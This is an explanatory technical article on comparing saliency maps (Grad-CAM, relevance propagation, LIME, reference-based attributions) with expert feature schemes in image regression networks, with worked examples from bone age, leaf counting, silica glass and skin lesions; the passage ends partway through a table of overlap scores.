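# Checking saliency maps against expert-defined features in image regression networks

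## Image regression, saliency maps and expert feature schemes

An image regression network is a neural network that takes an image and outputs a number on a continuous scale. *Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations for Multitarget Image Regression* (Vinogradova and Myers, 2023) gives a person's age and a count of tumour cells as examples of such numbers. Other examples are a child's bone age and the wind speed of a tropical storm. Experts already estimate many of these quantities by eye, using written rules about which parts of the image matter. When a network makes the same estimates accurately, people want to know whether it relies on the same parts. The usual check is to draw a saliency map, which scores each pixel or region of an input image by its importance to the network's output, and see whether the high scores fall on the features in the experts' rules.

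### From classifier to regression network

Most image regression networks are classifiers with a different last layer. A classifier ends in a softmax, a function that turns one raw score per class into probabilities that sum to one. Its training usually minimises the cross-entropy, a penalty that grows as the probability of the correct class shrinks. Lathuilière, Mesejo and colleagues (2018), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of Deep Regression*, started from two well-known classifiers, VGG-16 and ResNet-50, removed the softmax and put in a layer whose outputs are plain weighted sums, one for each number in the target. They then trained the networks to minimise the mean squared error. For a single output this is

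$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left(f(x_n)-y_n\right)^2$$

where $f(x_n)$ is the output for image $n$ and $y_n$ is the true value. An error of ten months costs a hundred times as much as an error of one month. Squared error is common but not compulsory: Sun, Dalton and colleagues (2025), in *Age Sensitive Hippocampal Functional Connectivity*, trained a network to predict age from brain scans and minimised the mean absolute error instead.

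One can also keep the softmax and divide the scale into bins. Lathuilière and colleagues point out that finer bins make training harder, while coarser bins make the predictions less precise. They also note that, unless someone designs a special penalty, the loss penalizes confusing two bins equally however far apart they are. Mistaking a ten-year-old's hand for an eleven-year-old's is then penalized as much as mistaking it for a seventeen-year-old's.

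The change of output also changes what a saliency map has to explain. In a classifier, a map for "cat" can leave out evidence for "dog", but a regression network with one output has no competing classes. Some image regions raise the predicted number, others lower it, and the prediction is the net result. The number usually has a unit. In *Toward Explainable AI for Regression Models*, Letzgus, Wagner and colleagues (2021) argue that the explanation should keep that unit and name a reference value, as in "why 120 months and not 100?". They discourage applying classifier methods to regression without adapting them.

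### The families of saliency methods

The methods below are all post-hoc, meaning that a researcher applies them to a finished network without changing how it was built or trained.

**Input gradients.** The oldest method computes the derivative of the output with respect to every input pixel, $\partial f/\partial x_i$, in one backward pass. A large value means that a small change in that pixel would change the output a lot. The derivative measures sensitivity, whereas attribution assigns each part of the input a share of the output, or of the output's difference from a reference value. Letzgus and colleagues show the difference on a linear model, $f(x)=\sum_i w_i x_i + b$. The gradient of pixel $i$ is $w_i$ for every image, but the pixel's contribution relative to a reference image $\tilde{x}$ is $w_i(x_i-\tilde{x}_i)$. If the weight is 5 and the pixel equals its reference value, the sensitivity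 is 5 and the contribution is zero. Gradients can also understate a pixel's importance. Christoph Molnar's textbook chapter *Saliency Maps* explains that once a unit inside the network has saturated, its gradient is zero, and the inputs that saturated it look unimportant.

**Layer-wise relevance propagation.** This method starts from the output value and shares it out backwards, layer by layer, until it reaches the pixels. Each unit $k$ passes its relevance $R_k$ to the units $j$ below it in proportion to what they contributed:

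$$R_j=\sum_k \frac{z_{jk}}{\sum_{j'} z_{j'k}}\,R_k$$

Here $z_{jk}$ is the contribution of unit $j$ to the activation of unit $k$. If a unit holds 12 months of relevance and two units below it contributed 3 and 1, they receive 9 and 3 months. As long as the rule leaves out the constant bias terms, the pixel scores add up to the prediction, which is useful when the predicted quantity has a unit of measurement, such as months.

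Masking, the direct approach, hides part of the image and measures how much the output changes. Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026), in *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, did this for networks that predict people's judgments of a picture's authenticity. They blacked out a square around each pixel at three sizes (3, 17 and 65 pixels wide) and averaged the drops in the predicted score. For a 224 by 224 pixel image, one map takes about 150,000 runs of the network.

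LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) is a masking method that needs less computation. It divides the image into superpixels, which are small patches of similar colour and texture, and hides random sets of them. Re Depaolini and Hasson used up to 150 patches per image, made 1,200 masked copies of each image and filled the hidden patches with the image's mean colour. They then fitted a linear model that predicts the network's output from which patches are visible. Each patch's score is its coefficient in this model, which is positive if the patch's presence raises the output and negative if it lowers it. Because the scores describe the linear model, they are useful only where that model reproduces the network's outputs well, and Re Depaolini and Hasson measured this fit for every image. Vinogradova and Myers filled the hidden patches with black instead, because their microscope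 images had black backgrounds.

### Grad-CAM for a single number

Grad-CAM builds a coarse saliency map from the activations of a convolutional layer, weighted by the gradient of the output. A convolutional layer slides small filters over its input, and each filter, or channel, produces a grid of activations known as a feature map. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), who introduced the method in *Grad-CAM*, designed it mainly for classifiers, but they note that the output in question can be any differentiable activation. A regression output $y$ qualifies. The steps are these:

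1. Run the image through the network and keep the feature maps $A^1,\dots,A^K$ of one convolutional layer, usually the last.
2. Compute the gradient of the output with respect to every cell of every feature map, $\partial y/\partial A^k_{ij}$.
3. Average each channel's gradients over its $Z$ cells to get one weight per channel:

$$\alpha_k=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

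4. Add up the feature maps, each multiplied by its weight:

$$M_{ij}=\sum_k \alpha_k A^k_{ij}$$

5. Optionally apply a ReLU, the function $\max(0,M_{ij})$, which sets negative values to zero.
6. Enlarge the grid to the size of the image by interpolation and lay it over the picture.

Take a layer with two channels of 2×2 cells, and suppose that the averaged gradients are $\alpha_1=+2$ and $\alpha_2=-3$. The feature maps are

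$$A^1=\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad A^2=\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

The weighted sum, and the same map after the ReLU, are

$$2A^1-3A^2=\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\-3&2\end{pmatrix}\quad\longrightarrow\quad\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\0&2\end{pmatrix}$$

Suppose the output is a bone age in months. The bottom-left cell has the largest effect of the four, and it lowers the prediction. After the ReLU the cell is blank, so a viewer can't tell it from empty background.

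For some networks, what the ReLU removes can be calculated exactly. The adapted ResNet-50 of Lathuilière and colleagues averages each final feature map and feeds the averages to one linear layer. In such a network, the cells of the signed map sum to the channels' contribution to the output, which here is $2+1-3+2=2$ months. After the ReLU sets the $-3$ to zero, they sum to 5.

Selvaraju and colleagues used the ReLU to keep only the pixels that support the chosen class, since negative pixels probably belong to other classes in the picture. A network that outputs a single number has no other classes, and regression studies handle negative values in different ways. Re Depaolini and Hasson keep the signs and colour positive regions red and negative ones blue. Font-Clos, Zanchi and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting the failure of two-dimensional silica glasses*, take the absolute value instead,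 as does *Uncovering the Background-Induced bias in RGB based 6-DoF Object Pose Estimation* (2023), a study of networks that estimate the position and rotation of objects. In the example, the absolute value makes the bottom-left cell the brightest, at 3, but the viewer can no longer tell whether that cell raises or lowers the prediction. Sun and colleagues kept the ReLU in LayerCAM, a relative of Grad-CAM.

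Keeping the ReLU in regression makes the map depend on how the target is expressed. Suppose the same network predicted the months left until the skeleton is mature, which is a constant minus the bone age. Its output would carry the same information and have the same errors, but every sign in the map would flip, and only the bottom-left cell would survive the ReLU. Two researchers who checked these two maps against the same list of bones could reach opposite conclusions about what is practically the same network.

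Step 3 can also mislead. In a network like VGG-16, with several fully connected layers after the last feature maps, the gradient can differ from cell to cell. Suppose the second channel's gradient is 0 in the bottom-left cell and −4 in the other three. The average is still −3, so the map still shows −3 at the bottom left, even though a small change in either channel's activation there might now have no effect on the output. *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* (2020) mainly criticizes this averaging and proposes a variant without it.

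The grid is also coarse. Font-Clos and colleagues' network took images 128 pixels wide, and its last convolutional block produced a 4×4 map, so each cell corresponded to a 32×32-pixel square. Interpolation makes such a map look smooth but adds no detail.

### Three kinds of expert feature scheme

An expert feature scheme is a written set of features, fixed before anyone examines the network, that experts use to judge the quantity the network predicts. There are three kinds of scheme, and what a saliency map has to match depends on the kind.

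Some schemes consist of named regions, such as particular bones of the hand, areas of the brain, or the eyes and mouth. A researcher can lay the saliency map over an atlas and add up the scores inside each region, but this only tests where the saliency falls.

Other schemes name features with graded states. A bone age manual, for instance, may describe how the end of a particular bone looks at each stage of growth. The expert's judgement depends on the bone's state, while the location stays the same. A saliency map that highlights the right bone therefore doesn't show which stage the network detected, or whether it instead measured something about that bone that the manual doesn't mention.

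The third kind is free markings, where experts draw on each image whatever they consider relevant, such as the outline of a lesion. Unlike named regions, these markings are specific to the image. They also vary between experts, so any agreement score (the measured overlap or correlation between a saliency map and the experts' regions) depends partly on who drew the markings.

The feature scheme should be defined before the saliency map is drawn. Sun and colleagues drew their maps first and then compared the highlighted brain regions with earlier findings on ageing, including cortical thinning, blood flow at rest and brain activity during visual problem-solving, among other things. That literature is so broad that many other regions could also have matched some finding in it.

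### Plausibility and faithfulness

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish two qualities of an explanation that people easily confuse. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people, or how well it fits what they expect or would say themselves. Faithfulness is how accurately it reflects what the network computes. An explanation can have either quality without the other. They give the example of a text generator trained on human-written explanations, whose output will sound right but isn't guaranteed to describe the model. They were writing about language, but the same distinction applies to images.

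A program that paints the wrist bones red on every hand X-ray, without using any network, would agree very well with a radiologist's scheme. But if a network had learned to read a clinic's label in the corner of the film, a faithful map would highlight the corner and look absurd.

Agreement with an expert feature scheme measures plausibility. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) warns against using plausibility as the only measure of an explanation. Faithfulness is much harder to measure because nobody has a correct map to compare with. Researchers instead use indirect tests, such as deleting the highlighted pixels or scrambling the network's weights. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis on language models, notes that such proxies rest on different assumptions and may capture different aspects of faithfulness.

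### The inference from overlap to use

These checks are meant to support the following argument. The network predicts the quantity well on images it has not seen, and its saliency map overlaps the features that experts use. Therefore, the network uses those features.

Font-Clos and colleagues simulated sheets of silica glass, in which atoms form rings, and trained a network to predict each sheet's disorder, defined as the variance of the ring sizes. A separate algorithm marked every ring that was not a hexagon as a defect. The Grad-CAM maps correlated strongly with these defects, though less so in the more disordered sheets, and the researchers concluded that the network focuses on the defects. This is probably right, but most of the support for it comes from the definition of the target rather than from the maps. A sheet made only of hexagons has no variance in ring size, so it's hard to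 see how a network could predict disorder without responding to the defects or to the distortions around them. Targets such as a storm's wind speed or a child's bone age are not defined by particular image features in this way.

In those harder cases the argument can fail for several reasons. Accuracy alone does not show what information a network relies on, because many things in an image vary with the target. The map may reflect the method that produced it, since a post-hoc explanation is an output of the explanation method and not of the model (*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology*, 2026). Analysis choices, such as the layer used, can also raise or lower the overlap. In the silica study, maps from the network's first convolutional block matched the defects best, although Grad-CAM is usually applied to the last convolutional layer.

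A saliency map may also overlap with experts' features for reasons unrelated to what the network has learned. These features are often large, central or high in contrast, so a map that follows contrast will overlap with them anyway. Another network with the same accuracy might give a different map, and one would then have to say which of the two the experts' scheme is meant to support. Even a faithful map that highlights the right bone doesn't show which property of the bone the network uses. The radiologist judges the bone's shape, while the network may be responding to its brightness or size.

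## What a saliency map explains when the output is a number

A saliency map can show that a network uses the experts' features only if the map explains the network's output. What needs explaining is fairly clear for a classifier, such as why the network output "cat" and not "no cat", but less clear for a regression network. A radiologist might want to know why a predicted bone age is 120 months when the child is 100 months old, or why it is 120 when a colleague estimated 130. These two questions about the same X-ray may have different answers.

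### The neutral point that regression lacks

Letzgus and colleagues argue from this difference that regression needs separate treatment. A two-class classifier computes a raw score that is positive for one class and negative for the other. A score of zero is the decision boundary and favours neither class, so we can explain a score by finding what moved it away from zero. Many attribution methods make this comparison, often implicitly. On a regression scale, however, zero is usually just another value, and sometimes an absurd one. If we explain a bone age of 120 months relative to zero, we mostly explain why the hand doesn't belong to a newborn. Letzgus and colleagues conclude that the user has to choose the reference value, because it is part of the question the user is asking.

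They illustrate this with an auction in which two people bid 1,100 and 900 and the item sells for the higher bid. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory, can be used to divide the price between the bidders. It adds the participants one at a time, in every possible order, and averages what each of them adds. The higher bidder adds 1,100 when added first and 200 when added second, an average of 650. The lower bidder adds 900 when added first and nothing when added second, an average of 450. So relative to a price of zero, they share the credit fairly evenly. But if the seller values the item at 1,000 and won't sell for less, only the 100 above that price needs explaining. All of it goes to the higher bidder, since the other one would not have bought the item.

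Training a classifier to decide whether the price exceeds 1,000, and then explaining the classifier, does not avoid the issue, because many functions cross 1,000 at the same point. For a price $P$ of 1,100, the function $P$ is 100 above the threshold, $P^2/1000$ is 210 above it, and $\tanh(P-1000)+1000$ is only 1 above it. All three give the same classification, so the classification does not determine how much there is to divide among the inputs.

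### Conservation

Conservation is the requirement that the attributions add up to the difference that needs explaining:

$$\sum_i R_i = f(x)-\tilde{y}$$

Here $R_i$ is the attribution of pixel or region $i$, $f(x)$ is the prediction and $\tilde{y}$ is the reference value. For a prediction of 120 months and a reference value of 100, the scores have to total 20 months, for example +26 for the wrist and −6 for the fingers. Because the scores are in months, we can add them up over a bone to find how many months it accounts for. The plain input gradient does not satisfy the requirement that the scores total $f(x) - \tilde{y}$, but the Shapley value, layer-wise relevance propagation and integrated gradients can. Integrated gradients adds up the gradients along a path from a reference input to the actual one.

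Any map can be made to satisfy conservation by multiplying its scores by a suitable constant so that they total 20 months. Letzgus and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote, and add that scores rescaled in this way are unlikely to reflect the true contributions. A map that fails the check leaves some months unaccounted for, but one that passes may still put months in the wrong place.

### Why a reference value is not enough

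Suppose that $a$ and $b$ measure how far two bones have developed, and that a network computes the bone age in months as

$$f(a,b)=10a+5b$$

For a child with $a=6$ and $b=8$ the prediction is 100 months. We ask why it is 100 and not 90. The function is linear, so each input's contribution is its weight times its distance from the reference input, and the Shapley value and integrated gradients both give exactly this result. But we still need a reference input, and many inputs have an output of 90:

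| Reference input $(a,b)$ | Output | Credit to $a$ | Credit to $b$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 8) | 90 | 10 | 0 |
| (6, 6) | 90 | 0 | 10 |
| (5.5, 7) | 90 | 5 | 5 |
| (7, 4) | 90 | −10 | 20 |

Compared with a child at (5, 8), only the first bone is more developed, so it gets all ten months. Compared with a child at (6, 6), the second bone gets all ten. In the comparison with (7, 4), the first bone counts toward a lower age. Every row satisfies conservation, uses the same network and reference value, and is correct for its comparison. If a radiologist's scheme included only the first bone, the map would match it perfectly with the reference input (5, 8) and not at all with (6, 6).

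A reference output alone therefore does not determine the attribution. Explaining why the network predicted 100 months and not 90 also requires specifying which 90-month hand to compare against.

One could pick the nearest input with an output of 90. In the example this is (5.2, 7.6), which gives the first bone a score of 8 months and the second a score of 2. But which input is nearest depends on the units of $a$ and $b$. With images, the nearest input may also differ only by faint changes to thousands of pixels and look nothing like a younger child's hand. Letzgus and colleagues note that a new reference value can create several new candidate inputs, and that choosing one of them may bias the explanation. They suggest averaging over many reference inputs, which takes more computation and reduces the bias but does not remove it. For bone age, a natural set would be the X-rays of many children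 whose predicted age is 90 months. The scores would then describe how this hand differs from typical hands at that age, which a radiologist might at least want to know.

### Building the reference value into a network

A layer-wise relevance map stays essentially the same whether the reference value subtracted from the output is 90 months or 110. The subtraction only changes a constant in the last layer, and the propagation rules leave such constants unexplained. Letzgus and colleagues propose two ways to make the map depend on the reference value.

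One option is retraining, in which a second network learns to predict $f(x)-\tilde{y}$ on images whose values lie in a relevant band around the reference. The last layer's constant is frozen so that the network can't solve the task by adjusting it. The map then explains the second network instead of the original, which is a serious drawback when checking the original against experts' features. Letzgus and colleagues warn that retraining can introduce new shortcuts or remove ones that the original network used. If the original relied on a clinic's label on the film and the second network didn't, the map would be falsely reassuring because it wouldn't show that shortcut.

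The alternative, restructuring, rewrites the last layers without changing the function. Let $h_j$ be the activations of the last hidden layer and $w_j$ their weights in the output. The goal is to find reference activations $\tilde{h}_j$ that produce the reference value, so that $\sum_j \tilde{h}_j w_j=\tilde{y}$, and then explain the differences $h_j-\tilde{h}_j$. Many sets of activations satisfy this equation. Letzgus and colleagues choose one by "flooding", which means subtracting the same amount $t$ from every activation, setting negative results to zero, and adjusting $t$ until the remaining activations produce $\tilde{y}$. Most of a strong activation becomes part of the reference, while weak activations stay in the explanation. They then replace each hidden unit with three ordinary ones so that relevance can pass through the shifted layer.

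In the auction, the price is the higher of two bids, which equals half their sum plus half their difference. A small network can therefore compute it with one hidden unit for the sum (2,000) and one for the difference (200), which contribute 1,000 and 100 to the price. With a reference price of 1,000, flooding subtracts 100 from both activations, and only these subtracted amounts are left to explain. Each unit now contributes 50, so the difference between the bids goes from a small part of the explanation to half of it.

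Flooding has the same problem shown in the table, though. If $a$ and $b$ in the bone example were the last hidden activations, flooding would subtract two thirds from each, and the credits would be 6.7 and 3.3 months. These credits would add another row to the table, chosen by a rule instead of by a person.

Letzgus and colleagues tested both approaches on five small datasets with 4 to 13 input variables, few enough to compute Shapley values as a standard of comparison. They scaled the error so that random attributions with the right total would score 1. Restructuring had errors between 0.12 and 0.61, depending on the dataset and reference value, and on average its error was over 22% lower than that of rescaling the original scores. Retraining improved on rescaling by 17%. These improvements are moderate, and the test doesn't cover images, which have far too many pixels for exact Shapley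 values.

### Faces and molecules

Letzgus and colleagues also applied restructuring to a VGG-16 image regression network that predicts age, using about 20,000 face photographs. They drew relevance maps for a baby, a 50-year-old and a 96-year-old, each relative to reference ages of 10, 40 and 80. For the 96-year-old, almost the whole face counts as evidence for a higher age relative to 10, while the area around the eyes stands out relative to 80. The eyes also dominate the baby's map relative to 10, but as evidence for a lower age. As the reference age rises, more of the score moves to the baby's hairline and hat. Letzgus and colleagues suggest that the hat may resemble white hair, but did not test this by editing the hat.

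The 50-year-old's map, computed with a reference value of 40, is nearly blank. The paper takes this to mean that the face has no features unusual for that age group. But the scores should sum roughly to the predicted age minus 40, so a blank map also suggests that the prediction was close to 40, or that the difference is spread very thinly across the map. The demonstration shows convincingly that the reference value changes the map. It can't show that any of the maps is right, because it uses only three faces and has no expert feature scheme to compare the maps with.

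Letzgus and colleagues' other demonstration isn't image regression, but it comes closer to a test with a known answer. The network takes a molecule as input, represented as a graph of atoms, and predicts the energy needed to pull it apart into atoms. When the prediction is explained relative to zero, most of the relevance falls on the atoms, and strong bonds are hard to tell from weak ones. They then retrained the network with a reference value based on the average energy per atom in molecules with only single bonds. In the new map of paracetamol, the double bond and the aromatic ring stand out, as a chemist would expect.

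They then took another molecule and stretched a single bond by 0.4 ångström. The scores around that bond changed in the retrained network's map, while the original network's map barely changed. However, the original network predicted an energy change of 1.45 electronvolts for the stretched molecule and the retrained one predicted 2.46, although their average errors on normal molecules were almost equal. Part of the difference between the maps may therefore come from the networks rather than the reference value.

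### What Grad-CAM shows instead

Grad-CAM cannot account for a reference value. It computes its weights from gradients, and subtracting a constant from the output leaves every gradient unchanged. It therefore gives the same map for "why 120 and not 100?" as for "why 120 and not 140?", although the first question is about evidence for a higher age and the second is about evidence for a lower one.

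Plain Grad-CAM shows where the layer's activation, weighted by its local effect on the output, pushes the number up. Selvaraju and colleagues describe the weights as a partial linearisation of the network, so they describe small changes around the current image. Where the signed scores add up exactly, as in the adapted ResNet-50 described earlier, their total is the prediction minus the last layer's constant. The map's reference value is therefore the output the network would give if all its final feature maps were zero. That value might be 3 months or 130, depending on how training happened to set the constant, and nobody would choose it as a comparison.

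The ReLU then removes the negative scores. This helps with classifiers, where Selvaraju and colleagues report that maps made without the ReLU locate objects less accurately. In regression, it hides the evidence for a lower value, so a viewer can't see that a mature wrist raised a prediction of 120 months while immature fingers lowered it.

This matters in the silica glass study, where Font-Clos and colleagues trained a network to predict the strain at which a simulated sheet breaks, besides predicting disorder. In sheets that broke early, the Grad-CAM maps peaked close to where the first bond failed, although the network had received no locations during training. A weak spot is a reason to predict a low strain, so its score is presumably negative. If so, a ReLU would have removed it from the map. Font-Clos and colleagues used absolute values, which kept the spot visible but removed its sign.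 *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) excludes absolute input gradients from its comparison of methods because they also lack a sign.

Another of their tests does preserve the direction. On sheets four times as large, they slid a window across the image and predicted the breaking strain at each position. The quarter of the area with the lowest predictions contained the actual fracture site nearly 75% of the time, compared with 25% for a randomly chosen quarter. This is better evidence than the map that the network responds to weak spots, because it uses the predictions themselves.

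One can recover the negative evidence either by leaving out the ReLU or by drawing a second map with all the gradients negated. Selvaraju and colleagues used negated gradients to find the regions that count against a class. For a regression network, the second map shows where activation lowers the output.

For classifiers with a single yes-or-no output, *Attention IoU* (Serianni, Zhu et al., 2025) takes the gradient of the output's absolute value. This flips the gradient when the output is negative, so the map always shows the evidence for the network's answer. It works because zero is the boundary between yes and no. The method doesn't transfer as easily to a regression output such as predicted age, which is always positive, so taking its absolute value changes nothing. One could use $|f(x)-\tilde{y}|$ instead, and the map would then show what pushes the prediction away from the reference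 value $\tilde{y}$, in either direction. But the map's scores still wouldn't add up to the difference between the prediction and the reference value.

Signed maps restore the direction of the evidence but do not supply a reference value. Vinogradova and Myers tried to provide both in their version of LIME. Their network estimated the strength of an optical distortion in a microscope image as 0.068 micrometres, when the true value was 0.093. To find out why it had not predicted 0.093, they gave more weight to masked copies of the image whose predictions were close to that value. Patches with positive scores then count as reasons for "not 0.093". They compared the map with a second image, in effect a reference input, for which the network had predicted the desired value. The highest-scoring patches overlapped with the largest differences between the two images. This check is sensible, but they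 show it for only one example.

### Counting leaves

Counting avoids some of these difficulties. Zero is a meaningful reference value, since it corresponds to a pot with no plant, and each leaf should add exactly one to the total. In *Understanding Deep Neural Networks For Regression In Leaf Counting*, Dobrescu, Giuffrida and Tsaftaris trained a VGG-16 network with a regression output on four sets of Arabidopsis and tobacco images from a 2017 leaf counting challenge. The network was off by 0.74 leaves on average and exactly right for 41% of the images. A ResNet-50 had done slightly better, but they preferred VGG-16 because its simple sequence of layers makes it easier to interpret.

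They drew two kinds of map. Guided backpropagation sends the gradient back to the pixels and drops negative values on the way. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a review, lists its inability to identify negative influence as a clear drawback. The other method was a signed form of layer-wise relevance propagation:

$$R_j=\sum_k\left(\alpha\,\frac{z^+_{jk}}{\sum_{j'} z^+_{j'k}}-\beta\,\frac{z^-_{jk}}{\sum_{j'} z^-_{j'k}}\right)R_k$$

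Here $z^+_{jk}$ and $z^-_{jk}$ are the positive and negative parts of the contribution of unit $j$ to unit $k$. Dobrescu and colleagues set $\alpha=2$ and $\beta=1$. A unit that holds one leaf of relevance then passes a total of +2 to the units that excited it and −1 to those that inhibited it, for a net total of one. These totals are the same whether the inhibition was strong or very weak. The map can therefore show where negative evidence lies, but the amount it shows depends partly on the choice of $\alpha$ and $\beta$.

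Both kinds of map highlighted the edges of the leaf blades in all four datasets. The background, the middles of the leaves and the petioles (leaf stalks) mattered little.

Dobrescu and colleagues then edited a picture of a plant with nine leaves. The network still counted nine after they replaced the centres of several leaves with soil texture, and again after they removed several petioles. When they pasted in an extra leaf that didn't touch the plant, it counted ten. On another plant, a black box over one leaf lowered the count from 13 to 12, while a box that covered no leaf left it at 13.

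These edits are the strongest part of the study because they test the network rather than the map. They are also evidence against some simpler explanations. A network that measured green area should have lowered its count when the centres were removed. One that measured only total edge length should have raised its count, because cutting out a centre creates a new inner edge. But the edits cover only a couple of plants, and the published counts are whole numbers, so a shift of a third of a leaf would not show.

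The same study shows that a relevance map can mislead viewers by highlighting a region that doesn't matter to the count. The maps for the last convolutional layer showed a strip of activity along the top of every image, away from the plant, whatever the background. When Dobrescu and colleagues set this top row of the feature maps to zero, the mean squared error went from 1.20 to 1.19 and the share of exact counts stayed at 41%. When they kept only the top row, the network was off by 9.71 leaves on average and never gave an exact count.

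They also found that about 40% of the units in the fully connected layers were mostly inactive, so they trained a smaller network with half as many units in those layers. Its error was about 10% higher, but the difference was not statistically significant. This suggests that the original network was larger than necessary. The result doesn't confirm the relevance scores of particular units, because the smaller network learned its own units from scratch.

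A counting task offers a rare chance to check the amounts in a saliency map as well as the locations, because for bone age or wind speed nobody knows what share of the relevance each region ought to have. If a network counts leaves one by one, the relevance inside each leaf's outline should add up to about one. If it estimates the plant's size and converts that into a typical number of leaves, big leaves should get more than one and small leaves less. Dobrescu and colleagues don't report these totals, although this is the test that counting suits best.

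### Whether these maps are explanations

The best argument for calling saliency maps explanations is that a map with a unit, a sign and a stated reference can be tested and found wrong. If a map assigns a relevance of one leaf to a leaf in the image, covering that leaf should lower the predicted count by about one. For a function that adds up its inputs, the attribution is exact once the reference input is fixed. People often explain numbers this way, for instance when they break down the difference between two electricity bills.

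Networks, however, do not simply add up their inputs. Take $f=ab$ at $a=2$ and $b=3$, with an output of 6. Relative to a reference input of (0, 0), the Shapley value gives each input a share of 3, but setting either input to zero lowers the output by 6. Image features often interact in this way. For example, an edge counts as part of a leaf only because of the other edges around it. The shares then depend on the rule for dividing up joint effects as well as on the reference input, and conservation does not determine which rule is right.

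A saliency map for a regression network also still shows only which locations in the image matter to the output. Serianni and colleagues acknowledge this limit for Grad-CAM, and Letzgus and colleagues leave explaining why a feature is important to future work.

On balance, a conserved map with a stated reference input explains only how the output for one input differs from the output for that reference, and only in terms of location. For a regression network, Grad-CAM with a ReLU explains less. It gives a useful hint about where to look but leaves part of the predicted number unexplained.

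| Kind of map | Question it can help to answer | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | Which pixels would change the number most if they changed slightly? | How much each pixel contributed |
| Grad-CAM with ReLU | Where does activation push the number up? | Evidence for a lower number; any chosen reference value |
| Signed Grad-CAM | Where does activation push the number up, and where down? | Any chosen reference value |
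| Absolute Grad-CAM | Where is the local effect strong in either direction? | The direction |
| Masking | How much does the number change if this region is hidden? | What would happen with another filling, or with several regions hidden at once |
| Conserved attribution with a reference input | How many months of the difference from this reference belong to each region? | Which property of the region matters; how else joint effects could be divided |

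## Skin lesions, chest X-rays and retinas: measuring overlap with expert markings

The networks in this section are all classifiers, which decide, for example, whether a mole is a melanoma or whether an X-ray shows a collapsed lung. Doctors have outlined what they look for on thousands of medical images, and researchers used those images to work out how to score a saliency map against an expert's marking. Most of these scoring methods need only a map and a marked region, so they also work for regression networks, such as one that predicts bone age.

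### Four measures

**Intersection over union (IoU)** compares two regions, so the map first has to become a region. One picks a threshold and keeps every pixel with a higher score. If $M$ is the set of kept pixels and $E$ is the expert's region, then

$$\text{IoU}=\frac{|M\cap E|}{|M\cup E|}$$

Intersection over union (IoU), also called the Jaccard index, is the area two regions share divided by the total area they cover together. Some studies instead use the Dice coefficient, which is twice the shared area divided by the sum of the two areas. Dice gives higher numbers for the same overlap (an IoU of 0.5 is a Dice of 0.67) but ranks results in the same order.

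**Hit rate** is the share of images in which the map's highest point falls inside the expert's region. It needs no threshold, but it uses only the map's peak.

**Saliency share** is the sum of the scores inside the region divided by the total for the image. It doesn't need a threshold either. A map can get a perfect share by highlighting only one corner of the region, since the measure doesn't penalize it for missing the rest.

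**Rank correlation** suits schemes that list regions by importance. One ranks the regions by their saliency, ranks them again by the experts' opinion, and compares the two orders. Spearman's version, for $n$ regions without ties, is

$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $d$ is the difference between a region's two ranks. The result is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones. If the map swaps the top two of four regions and gets the others right, $\rho$ is 0.8.

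### The chance level

Suppose the expert's region covers 20% of the image and the thresholded map covers 10%. If the map's pixels are scattered at random, a fifth of them land in the expert's region, so the shared area is 2% of the image. Together, the two cover 20 + 10 − 2 = 28% of the image, and the expected IoU is 2/28, or about 0.07.

The highest possible IoU for a map of this size is 0.5, because even when the whole map lies inside the region, the shared area is 10% of the image and the combined area is 20%. A map placed at random would score about 0.07.

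Real maps consist of blobs rather than scattered pixels, which raises the chance level a little. In the extreme case, a compact blob lands entirely inside the region a fifth of the time and otherwise misses it completely, so its average IoU is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10. A map that highlights the entire image scores higher than both, with an IoU of 0.20, although it contains no information.

| Measure | Random map | Best possible |
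|---|---|---|
| IoU (map covers 10%, region 20%) | 0.07 to 0.10 | 0.5 |
| Hit rate | 20% | 100% |
| Saliency share | 20% | 100% |
| Rank correlation | 0 on average | 1 |

Randomly ordered regions give a rank correlation of zero only on average. With $n$ regions, the standard deviation is $1/\sqrt{n-1}$, which is 0.5 for five regions. A single comparison between a map and an expert's list of five regions could therefore easily give a correlation of 0.5 by chance.

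A random map is also an easy opponent, since a map that simply follows contrast would often beat it.

### Skin lesions and the choice of threshold

Dermatologists look for certain patterns in magnified photographs of moles. Nunnari, Kadir and Sonntag, in *On the overlap between Grad-CAM saliency maps and explainable visual features*, used a public dataset in which experts had outlined five such patterns: globules, streaks, pigment network, negative network and milia-like cysts. At least one pattern appeared in 1,963 of the images. They trained a VGG-16 and a ResNet-50 to sort skin lesions into eight diagnoses and drew a Grad-CAM map for the diagnosis each network chose. They scaled each map to run from 0 to 1, then thresholded it at every value from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1.

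For one melanoma image, the IoU varies widely with the threshold. At a threshold of 0, the map covers the whole image and the IoU is 0.064, so the marked patterns cover 6.4% of the image. The IoU of the VGG-16 map rises to 0.243 at a threshold of 0.6 and drops to 0.059 at 0.9. The ResNet-50 map peaks at 0.174, at thresholds of 0.3 and 0.4. The two networks score about the same at 0.3 (0.189 for VGG-16 and 0.174 for ResNet-50), but at 0.7 VGG-16 scores more than twice as high (0.216 compared with 0.101).

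Over the whole dataset, the best threshold ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, depending on the pattern and the network:

| Pattern | VGG-16: best threshold | VGG-16: mean IoU | ResNet-50: best threshold | ResNet-50: mean IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Globules | 0.6 | 0.067 | 0.5 | 0.079 |
| Milia-like cysts | 0.6 | 0.019 | 0.7 | 0.032 |
| Negative network | 0.4 | 0.044 | 0.6 | 0.100 |
| Pigment network | 0.5 | 0.141 | 0.3 | 0.133 |
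| Streaks | 0.7 | 0.062 | 0.6 | 0.041 |
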